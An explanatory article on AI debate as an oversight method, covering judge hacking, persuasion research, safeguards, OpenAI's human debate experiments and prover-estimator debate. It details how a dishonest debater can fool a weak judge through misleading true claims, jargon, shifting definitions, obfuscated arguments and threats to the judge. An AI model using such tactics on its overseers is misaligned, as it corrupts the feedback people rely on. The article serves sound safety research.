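# Structured arguments, fact-checking, multiple judges and delayed verdicts as defences against manipulation in AI debate

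## Debate, its judge and four safeguards against manipulation

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or another AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer wins. The judge is usually less capable or less informed than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is now one of several proposals in scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research that seeks ways to give AI systems accurate feedback when human judges have limited skill and time.

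Debate is meant to address a weakness in how developers commonly train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare a model's responses, and training rewards the model for producing more of what they prefer. Those preferences can reflect things other than correctness, including a response's length, its persuasiveness and its agreement with the annotator's own views (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*). A model can therefore earn more reward by pleasing annotators than by being right. Debate adds a second system that is rewarded for exposing errors in the first one's answer. But a fallible judge still decides, and both debaters can exploit whatever errors that judge is prone to.

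### The game and its central assumption

In the simplest version of the game, both debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning, and the game is zero-sum because only one can win. Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their answers, which may be the same. Experimenters usually assign opposing answers to a question whose solution they already know, so that they can count how often the judge picks the right one.

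A short exchange can stand in for a very long one. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters discuss where to go on holiday, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A complete case for either place would be an enormous tree of arguments and replies. But if each debater always picks the argument that most damages its opponent's case, the single path they follow is evidence about the whole tree.

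Irving and colleagues give this a mathematical form by replacing the judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. *H* outputs 1 to accept a claim and 0 to reject it. If one system presents a single argument *x* about a question *q*, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1", which make up the complexity class NP. If an opponent may reply with *y*, the form becomes "there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question's length, debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues present these results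 only as analogies and do not expect real systems to achieve this.

In practice, the method depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater does best by telling the truth, because an opponent will find the flaw in anything else and show it to the judge. Whether it holds in a given setting has to be tested empirically. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) treats it as a hypothesis about the limit of optimal debate, and adds that even strong human debaters fall short of that limit, for instance by misreading the text they are arguing about.

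Under this formula, a false answer should lose because, for every argument *x* supporting it, the opponent has a reply *y* that brings *H* down to 0. But if the judge has a blind spot, so that it accepts some argument for the false answer whatever the opponent replies, the false answer wins under perfect play, even if the opponent finds the flaw and states it plainly.

Random human errors do less damage than systematic ones. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on human biases or emotions. A low average error rate is not very reassuring either. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, warns in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that trained debaters could concentrate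 their questions where people make mistakes.

### Winning without being right

Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. A debater can do this with false statements, with true statements that mislead, or with stylistic choices such as length, jargon and a confident tone.

An invented example illustrates all of these. An inspection report on a footbridge records that two of its forty bolts have cracked, that those two hold the main span, and that the inspector refused to approve reopening. Both debaters have read the report, but the judge has not. They debate whether the bridge is safe to reopen. Debater A argues that it is, and opens with "The inspector approved the bridge in March." Debater B answers, "The inspector refused approval because two bolts have cracked." A replies, "Thirty-eight of the forty bolts are sound, which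 any competent engineer would recognise as a fastener-integrity ratio of 95 per cent." B closes with "The two cracked bolts hold the main span."

A's opening is false, but the judge cannot open the report and has only B's word against it. A's second turn begins with a statement that is true but misleading, because some bolts matter more than others. A fact-checker who looked only at the bolt count would pass it. The rest of the turn adds only style, since thirty-eight out of forty is 95 per cent and the technical phrase just repeats the count, while the mention of competent engineers makes disagreement feel ignorant. B has told the truth twice and answered the misleading point, but a judge who counts bolts, or who trusts whoever sounds more technical, may still choose A.

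Psychologists have names for several of these weaknesses. Liu and colleagues describe verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer answers whether or not the extra text improves them, and pro-jargon bias, a tendency to take specialised language as a sign of expertise even when it adds no substance. They also describe anchoring, which is being swayed by whatever information came first, and overlooking logical fallacies. Irving and colleagues worried most about belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. In the footbridge case, A starts with an advantage if the judge walks over that bridge every day.

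True but misleading claims may be the hardest of these to police. Buhl and colleagues observe that a debate over whether a research paper contains untrue claims might miss a paper whose claims are all true but subtly misleading. Irving and colleagues propose telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has revealed it, but this helps only if the judge can follow the opponent's explanation.

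A judge who ignored a debater's style altogether would lose useful information. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda notes that people without expertise can judge how far to trust an expert from tone, confidence and crispness. But a debater rewarded for winning can learn to produce these cues regardless of the merits of its case.

### How persuasive AI systems have become

All this matters more because AI systems are skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, then rated it again. Elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists at a major international competition, shifted opinion by 8.3 points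 relative to a neutral chat. AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average, and could win cash prizes.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54. When the experimenters limited an AI system to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since been coached fell to zero. Across the groups, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

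These experiments measured how far an AI system can move people's opinions on policy questions, which have no agreed right answer, when nobody argues the other side. In a debate, an opponent might cancel much of that effect, but would be addressing the same kind of judge, who on this evidence is poor at noticing false claims and easily impressed by a large number of them. The effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, but few debate judges could wait that long before deciding.

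### Four safeguards

Structured formats are rules for what debaters may say and in what form, order and length. They affect style most directly. Under a limit of ten words per turn, A could have given the bolt count but not the fastener-integrity ratio, while all of B's statements would have fitted. Irving and colleagues favoured short statements partly for security, because they thought a single short sentence was unlikely to manipulate a person into doing something dangerous. Some formats also include cross-examination, which holds debaters to their exact earlier claims and so makes false or shifting statements harder to maintain. The drawback of structured formats is that some truths do not fit them. Buhl and colleagues give the example of research taste, which people acquire from many cases and may struggle to defend as a chain of deductions. Obfuscated arguments are also still possible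 in structured debates. These are long arguments known to contain a flaw that neither debater can efficiently locate.

To guard against false statements, debaters need to make claims that the judge can check. They usually do this with verified quotes, passages that software has confirmed appear word for word in the source text. Irving and colleagues saw the need for this early on. They wrote that debaters may reveal small parts of a source too large for the judge to read, but that debate works only if what they reveal cannot be a lie; nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin stays hidden. A judge who insisted on verified quotes would have noticed that A had none for the inspector's approval. But the bolt count might come straight from the report, and marking it as verified could even make it more persuasive. The method also needs a source that everyone trusts, which many questions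 lack.

Another remedy is to ask several judges and combine their verdicts. Irving and colleagues' first answer to belief bias was a majority vote, but a panel can help against any form of manipulation that works on only some of its members. An engineer on the footbridge panel would see through the jargon and, if the judges deliberate before voting, could explain to the rest why two bolts outweigh thirty-eight. Each verdict takes more judging time, and the benefit depends on the judges making different mistakes. Five people who all defer to technical language will be misled as reliably as one. This problem of correlated errors is at least as worrying when the judges are copies of one AI model.

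Rules for delayed verdicts may require the judge to read the full debate, pause, or reach a set level of confidence before deciding. The delay is meant to let first impressions of style fade and give the judge time to think of questions, such as which bolts have cracked. The psychological evidence is mixed. Irving and colleagues cite two studies in which time pressure affected belief bias and one in which it did not. Extra time can also entrench an error. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people two-choice questions on law, surgery and translation, along with answers from GPT-4, an older model, and had them research the answers online. Participants became more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. Delay also reduces throughput. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists throughput and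 limited attention among the bottlenecks in human supervision. UK AISI leaves open whether extra reflection is worth losing the training data that judges could have produced in that time.

### How researchers test a debate

Judges' accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline is the judge answering alone, which Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call direct question-answering in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. A more demanding one is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for one answer. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the researchers involved, Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline in their experiments. In a typical version, the judge can question the consultant for as many rounds as in a debate. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge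 who always believes the consultant scores 50 per cent. If judges are more accurate with debate than with consultancy, the presence of an opponent is probably the reason.

That baseline may overstate debate's advantage. A real AI adviser might be right far more than half the time, and a judge who simply deferred to it would then score well. In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant picks the answer it argues for, which is closer to how people use chatbots. This variant also introduces automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

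Experimenters also find it difficult to study debaters more capable than the judge while knowing the correct answer themselves. Many use information asymmetry, in which debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". This is convenient, but supplying the right passage is enough only when the judge lacks information. A judge who cannot follow an argument may have every relevant fact and still go wrong. *When does debate help a weak judge* notes that earlier results tended to favour debate when the judge lacked evidence that the debaters could supply, and when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

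The risk of manipulation also depends on whether the debaters have learned from the judge. In an evaluation, researchers prompt existing models to argue and measure how often judges choose correctly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is an "inference-only" study of this kind. The debaters may happen to exploit a judge's weakness, but nothing in the procedure reinforces it. In training, each verdict becomes a reward and the debater learns whatever wins more often, so a trick that first worked by accident can become a habit. Google DeepMind researchers write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that convincing an AI judge to give high rewards is often easier than solving the task. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that training a model against its own verdicts, with no answer key, fails because those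 verdicts do not reliably track correctness.

Training also tends to replace the human judge with a model, because human time is expensive. Irving and colleagues suggest training the model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates. Debaters can then exploit both the errors people make and the errors the model makes in imitating them. Buhl and colleagues ask for separate evidence that each kind of error is small.

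Full training runs are expensive, so some researchers approximate them. *debate with self play best of n optimization* describes one such method, best-of-N, in which a debater drafts several speeches and delivers the most promising one. This exposes the judge to some of the pressure that training would create, without changing the model. Training pressure also helps honest debaters, who learn which explanations a judge can follow, so tests with untrained debaters may understate a safeguard's value as easily as overstate it.

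## OpenAI's human debates: explicit claims and cross-examination

Before language models could argue well enough to test debate, researchers at OpenAI tested it with people. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes debates they ran in the second half of 2019, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) covers the work up to December 2020. In each debate, two people who understood a physics problem argued over its answer in front of a judge who did not. The honest debater told the truth and defended the correct answer, while the dishonest debater defended a clearly worse answer and could use any trick. The team looked for tricks that beat the honest debater, then changed the rules to block them.

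Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full, but chose physics partly because its concepts would be unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. A puzzle about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could easily explain why. The team did not expect debate to work for answers that people know only from observation.

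At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It would compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed, and the team then brought in better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

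The team dropped the statistical comparison and instead aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, after at most ten minutes, with everyone involved feeling that dishonesty was a losing strategy. This target was quicker to check, which helped because the team kept changing its rules. As a result, the project produced a detailed list of tricks but very few measurements.

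### Why free text favoured the dishonest debater

A debate is supposed to narrow until the judge has only a small, clear question to decide. In free text, debates often didn't narrow. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or called them too vague to answer. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. In many debates, the two sides ended up repeating the most appealing part of their case in slightly different words.

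Dishonest debaters also gained by choosing how to break the problem down. They could divide a physics problem in an unhelpful way and then make true statements that led, within that framework, to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking this breakdown instead of building their own.

More attentive judges would not necessarily have solved this. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described a listener who knows no physics and hears two physicists each claim that the other has made a mistake. The listener cannot tell which alleged mistake to look into, however closely they follow the exchange. The debaters usually can, and the team tried to write rules that would use their knowledge.

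### Explicit claims and a choice of which to pursue

The first remedy for evasion was to make debaters state their arguments as separate claims. Under the rules in *Writeup*, each debater supports a position with two to four claims, within a total of 250 characters. Both write at the same time, so neither gains from going first or last, and both have to build their own case. Each then lists objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. The debater who receives an objection must concede or challenge it.

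In the next round, both sides argue only about one of the challenged objections. This repeats until no challenged objections remain or the debate reaches a fixed depth. The judge reads the earlier rounds for context but judges only the last one, and whoever wins that round wins the debate, so a debater can no longer escape a damaging point by changing the subject.

A lot depends on who chooses the objection to pursue. In the 2019 rules, the team let the dishonest debater choose, to test the worst case. If control alternates at random, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question, and the debate may never end. The later rules therefore deduct a small part of a debater's score for each choice. An honest debater who knows where the error lies can accept several deductions, because exposing it wins the debate and makes up for the lost points, whereas a dishonest debater facing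 a sound argument keeps losing points without finding an error.

When the debate must narrow to one claim, a debater can mislead with a set of claims that are each true but jointly misleading, like the bolt count in the footbridge example. The honest debater then has no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore add a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can pursue that question and explain why the true claims do not support the conclusion.

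### Judging which answer is better

The team also stopped asking judges whether claims were true. Some sentences have no clear truth value, such as "the King of France is bald" when France has no king, and a dishonest debater can use up a debate quibbling over whether they are true. In the revised format, both debaters answer the same question and the judge decides which answer is better. A cautious answer can then beat a confident one if the debater who gave it shows that the confidence is unjustified.

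Rewarding the better answer still leaves an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 98 per cent likely, but the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. In 98 of 100 such cases, the claim turns out true and the exaggerated figure looks better. Barnes and Christiano therefore score stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best average score by reporting what it believes. Under the logarithmic rule, a common choice, the exaggerating debater would lose nearly twice as many points on average as the honest one, because the rule penalises its rare misses heavily.

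This rule could let debaters manipulate judges. Barnes told Filan that once judges ask which answer is better, debaters can argue about the consequences of the verdict. She compared this to American policy debate, where a team may claim that the judges have a moral duty to vote for it whatever the merits of the motion. In the extreme case, a debater could threaten the judge with terrible suffering for choosing the other side. In its experiments and theory, the team mostly assumed that judges would follow their instructions, and Barnes thought researchers would need to study what happens when a debater persuades judges not to.

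### Cross-examination against shifting definitions

Making debaters write short, separate claims also helped dishonest debaters exploit ambiguity. It is hard to define an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters, so short claims tend to be ambiguous, and a dishonest debater can choose the meaning later. The debater asserts a statement X and also asserts that X implies the desired conclusion Y. X has one meaning that is true but does not imply Y, and another that implies Y but is false. The debater uses the true meaning if the opponent challenges X, and switches to the false one if the opponent challenges the step from X to Y. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument. The judge cannot just punish ambiguity, because honest debaters are inevitably ambiguous too.

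Asking the debater what X means does not help much by this stage, because the debater already knows which part of the argument is under attack and can adjust its answer. Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might later need, but there were far too many possible claims. The solution, which grew out of a conversation with a colleague, Chelsea Voss, is to have the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, rather than the current debater.

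The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot tell which meaning would be convenient. If it answers consistently, it has fixed the meaning of X, and the honest debater can attack the part of the argument that is false under that meaning. If it answers at random, the honest debater can repeat the question until two answers contradict each other. The rules allow questions and answers of up to 200 characters each, and a debater may ask the same question around ten times and choose which answer to show. The judge sees only the answers a debater quotes, so the rest take up none of the judge's time.

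The mathematical model gives a similar result. Suppose the debaters disagree about a computation with exponentially many steps. The dishonest debater states what the computer's memory contains at the start, the middle and the end. If the judge could read those contents in full, the honest debater would challenge whichever half contains an error and keep halving it until a single step remained. But if the memory is too large to write down, the dishonest debater can describe the middle state vaguely and adjust it to suit either half. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask an earlier copy of the dishonest debater for individual bits of that state, and the copy must answer without knowing which half is in dispute. Barnes and colleagues report that this extends what debate can settle in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential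 time. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

Saving a copy is easy with a language model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) notes that it is enough to query the same model with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context. People can't be copied, so the OpenAI team devised two ways to imitate this. In the first, debaters tell each other in advance as much as possible about how they would answer. If an answer still comes as a surprise, they go back to the round where the disputed statement appeared, agree on what it means and replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep forcing replays.

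The second imitation uses teams of two. A debater's partner stays out of the room, then reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the question in place of the debater or alongside the debater. In the 2019 version, a member of the opposing team then tries to tell the partner's answer from the debater's, and wins the debate by guessing correctly. The researchers had not tested this when they published *Writeup*. A reader pointed out a flaw in a reply to Barnes and colleagues: a team that expects to lose should always call for such a guess, because even a blind guess is right half the time.

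Barnes and colleagues also had doubts about the machine version of cross-examination, which rewards a dishonest debater for answers that match those of its own copies but that its opponent cannot predict. These goals conflict because the opponent is normally a copy of the same model. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to depart from), and that training might therefore produce strange or unstable behaviour.

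### The iceberg question

In one of the team's favourite problems, a piece of ice with a large air bubble inside floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

The water level stays the same. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the ice melts into just enough water to fill the space the iceberg had taken up below the surface. A 90-kilogram iceberg displaces 90 litres of water. If the bubble takes up 10 of those litres, the ice takes up the other 80. When the air escapes, the ice sinks a little until it fills all 90 litres on its own.

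In one of the team's debates, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower when the air escapes, so its displacement increases and water spills over the side. The premise is true only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, whose volume below the waterline rises from 80 litres to 90. But water would spill only if the ice and the air together displaced more, and their combined displacement stays at 90 litres.

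In free text, the dishonest debater may never have to address this point. *Writeup* quotes an exchange about floating ice in which the honest debater asks whether the level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asks what "varying" means, then demands an explanation of a different matter, which leaves the original question unanswered and gives the judge a new one to consider.

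Explicit claims stop the opponent from changing the subject, but not from using a word in two senses. If the honest debater challenges the claim that displacement increases, the opponent defends it by talking about the ice alone. If the honest debater instead challenges the step from displacement to spilling, the opponent talks about the whole iceberg, for which more displacement would raise the water. A judge concentrating on the final round sees only one of these meanings. The honest debater could explain that the word meant something else two rounds earlier, but this takes many characters and is hard to follow, and the team found that it did not work reliably.

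With cross-examination, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent, saved when the argument first appeared, whether the displacement includes only the ice or both the ice and the air. If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion, because the ice can take up more room while the total stays at 90 litres. If the copy says both, the honest debater attacks the premise, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the refusal to the judge. Barnes and colleagues present this sequence as what should happen when both sides play well, but they do not say how many judges it convinced.

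### Obfuscated arguments

Evasion and ambiguity both depend on an honest debater who knows where the error is but cannot make the judge see it. The team then met a case in which the honest debater did not know where the error was. Barnes was arguing both sides of a problem about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was fairly sure that, without friction, both jets must reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was confident this was wrong but could not find the faulty step.

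Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for such arguments, and in formal logic it works as follows. The dishonest debater must defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together, these two claims imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. (In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.) The honest debater knows there is an error but has only an even chance of challenging the right claim.

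The dishonest debater can then split each claim again. To defend A, it picks another uncertain statement B and asserts both "if B, then A" and that this conditional implies A. It does the same for the second claim with a statement C. There are now four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, still with only one false. An honest debater who guesses which claim to challenge at each split has less than a one in a thousand chance of reaching the false one, so the judge will almost certainly examine a true claim.

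If judges penalised every long argument that the opposing debater said contained a hidden error, dishonest debaters could get honest arguments penalised too. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. The honest debater shows that it is composite by running a primality test and proving that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater cannot say which of these claims is false without finding a factor. The dishonest debater replies that the proof of the primality test also contains an error, and claims to be equally unable to locate it.

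Barnes and Christiano concede that in this example an honest debater could probably persuade the judge that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, but they could not find a comparable giveaway in the physics debates. They thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments on the same questions also became long. In two that they sketched, less than half the argument came to about 30 claims, and judges would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

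The new rules don't remove the problem, because they all depend on what the honest debater knows. Choosing which claim to pursue helps only a debater who knows where the error is, and the penalty for each choice discourages repeated guessing. Cross-examination catches a debater who changes position, but a debater making an obfuscated argument can define every term and answer every question consistently. The honest debater may suspect the argument, perhaps because they have found such problems easier to solve using energy than forces. Like research taste, this suspicion is hard to defend step by step.

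This difficulty did not appear in the theory because it assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic limits, debate can be trusted only on arguments small enough to search for a single error or robust enough to hold despite a few errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduced prover-estimator debate, a protocol that offers a formal way to avoid the problem for arguments that meet a stability condition.

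### How strong the evidence is

The OpenAI write-ups are useful mainly as a catalogue of the tactics people use to win debates dishonestly. They give no count of debates, no accuracy figures for judges with and without each rule, and no sign that any version reached the 90 per cent target. The evidence for cross-examination is that it seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples. Talking to Filan, Barnes hesitated to call the work experiments and said "fiddling around" was closer. On obfuscated arguments, she said the team had written a number of them, "eyeballed them" and judged that a practised debater could produce more. She was pessimistic herself, but did not think this had established the problem firmly enough that others had to believe it.

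A single convincing example is enough to show that a trick exists, and the iceberg argument is easy to check on paper. Showing that a rule defeats the trick requires many debates, judges who do not know what result the researchers hope for, and opponents who try hard to get around the rule. The team planned a similar test. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* advertised for people skilled in argument and deception who believed they could beat trained honest debaters. The judges would be screened Mechanical Turk workers, who would have five minutes for the final round. If the protocol held up, the team would recruit more attackers or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The December update describes the obfuscated arguments that people could construct but gives no win rates from such a contest.

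That update does show how much care a proper test would need. Workers recruited online gave poor judgements, so the team accepted only those who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. It also added a person solely to settle what the original question meant, so that debaters would not spend time arguing over its wording.

Most later experiments with people used other formats. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, for example, used free text with quotations from a source and let judges ask questions. UK AISI notes that this study did not use cross-examination, and lists replicating the benefit of cross-examination in human experiments as an open research problem. It warns that such experiments will be difficult to design, because experimenters cannot fully reproduce a snapshot of a debater's mind.

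There appears to be no later test with human debaters. Theoretical work has continued. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a model where one debater states the probability of each next step in a computation and the other may accept it or stop the debate and dispute it. The most similar practical work with language models is perhaps *Cross-Examiner* (2025), a tool that asks a model yes-or-no follow-up questions and checks whether the answers fit its earlier explanation. It looks for the same kind of inconsistency, but without an opposing debater or a judge.

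## Prover-estimator debate: probabilities in place of speeches

An honest debater loses to obfuscated arguments when it must point to an error that neither side can find. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced a format that drops this requirement. One debater, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, replies only with probabilities. Neither makes a speech, so the format is stricter than any of the rules OpenAI tried.

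### One round

Suppose the question is whether most of ninety published trials of a drug support it. (The case is invented.) The prover answers yes, and the estimator gives the probability that this is correct, say 0.3. The first round then runs as follows:

1. The prover says whether 0.3 is too low, too high or about right. Here it says too low.
2. It splits the claim into ninety sub-claims, one for each trial, of the form "this trial is sound and found a benefit". A rule fixed in advance turns the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the main claim. In this case the rule is a majority vote.
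3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other. Twenty trials from one laboratory, for instance, might all share a fault.
4. The prover picks the sub-claim whose estimate it thinks is furthest from the truth, say trial 17.

Trial 17 becomes the new main claim, and the debaters repeat the process until they reach a question that a person can answer directly, such as whether the researchers registered a particular outcome before the trial began. The judge answers only that question, using evidence from a copy of the prover that has seen none of the debate and so cannot tailor the evidence to it. OpenAI's cross-examination used the same method.

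The estimator never has to locate an error. *Avoiding Obfuscation* compares the estimator to someone reviewing a messy computer program, who may be unable to find a bug but can tell that there probably is one and ask for more tests.

### How the scoring works

After each split, the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability for the main claim with the probability that its new estimates imply. If the estimator gave the drug 0.3, but its estimates for the individual trials make a majority 90 per cent likely, the two figures differ by 0.6. A prover that called 0.3 too low gains an amount proportional to that difference, and one that called it too high loses the same amount. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The protocol calculates the score from one random set of answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities, which gives the same result on average. In the last round,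 the judge's answer replaces the new estimates.

The stakes rise by a fixed factor, ρ (rho), each round. An estimator that misstates the main claim must eventually either give accurate figures, which contradict its earlier ones, or face the judge. By then the stakes are high enough that the penalty exceeds its earlier gains. The prover also receives a small opening reward if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches its answer, and it earns nothing else when both sides know the truth and report it.

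### A hundred steps, one of them false

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and its conclusion follows only if all of them hold. One step is false, but neither debater can find it. An estimator that is confident the conclusion is false can report that exactly one step fails and that each is equally likely to be the one, which gives every step a 0.99 probability of being true.

The prover must now pick a step and say whether its probability estimate is too low or too high. If the prover says "too low", it gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is true and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, so on average it gains nothing. The average is also zero if it says "too high". To gain on average, the prover would have to know more than the estimator about where the error is.

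Sound arguments of the same shape are hard to judge. If the 100 steps are independent, estimates of 0.99 each give the conclusion a probability of 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Estimates of 0.999 give about 90 per cent. A difference of less than one percentage point per step can therefore change the conclusion from probably false to probably true, and a judge who reads a single step cannot tell which estimate is right. If the steps are not independent, estimates of 0.99 each are compatible with any probability from 0 per cent, if exactly one step always fails, to 99 per cent, if the steps either all hold or all fail.

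A dishonest estimator can exploit this. Suppose that all 100 steps are true, the debate has a single split, and the stakes rise by a factor of 4. An honest estimator would accept the conclusion, and the prover would receive the opening reward of 1/16, or about 0.06. A dishonest estimator insists that the conclusion is false and again gives each step a probability of 0.99. The prover picks a step and the judge confirms it, but the prover gains only 0.01, so the estimator loses much less by lying.

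### The stability condition

The protocol therefore guarantees a reward only to provers whose arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

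The drug trials are much more stable. Suppose 60 of the 90 support the drug. At least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so an estimator that insists there is no majority must lower its estimates for the supporting trials by 0.25 on average. The prover can pick one of the trials the estimator doubts most and gain at least 0.25 when the judge confirms it. That is four times the opening payment in the example above, so lying no longer benefits the estimator. Here ρ is 4.

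The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability using the conditional probability of each sub-claim given the ones before it. This left an error in the main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed. The July 2026 version lists them as authors and uses the probability of each sub-claim on its own.

Setting ρ to 100 would make the protocol work for the 100-step argument in principle, but the opening reward would shrink to 1/10,000. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half doesn't help either. Each split has a ρ of 2, and it takes seven splits to reach single steps. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of splits, which is 2^7 = 128 here, so checking all 100 steps would take less work.

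Mathematical proofs and other long deductions fail the condition for this reason. Arguments that combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in much of empirical science and law, are more likely to meet it. *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests having software check the mathematical sub-claims and using prover-estimator debate for the rest. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the first version, says that a prover can build a stable argument whenever it has enough independent pieces of evidence. It leaves open how often such evidence exists and whether a human judge could tell that it is independent.

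Beth Barnes, who led the OpenAI experiments, praised the mathematics in a comment on that post but did not think it should much change anyone's view of the problem. The protocol does not solve the examples in her original write-up. She wanted a way to distinguish dishonest obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are just as long and delicate, but in which the debaters could quickly find any flaw. The proof that a primality test works is one of these honest arguments, because the debaters understand the mathematics well enough to spot a bad lemma. Prover-estimator debate gives neither kind of argument a worthwhile reward. This is safe, but it leaves out some things the debaters know and could have explained.

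### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem guarantees that an honest prover earns at least the opening payment on average, however powerful the estimator is, if it can answer every sub-claim correctly and has a stable argument. It also guarantees that, for any prover, an estimator with only moderately more computing power than the prover can limit the prover's average score to roughly the opening payment multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover trained to maximise its score should therefore learn to answer correctly. The limit on the score does not depend on stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by choosing an unstable argument.

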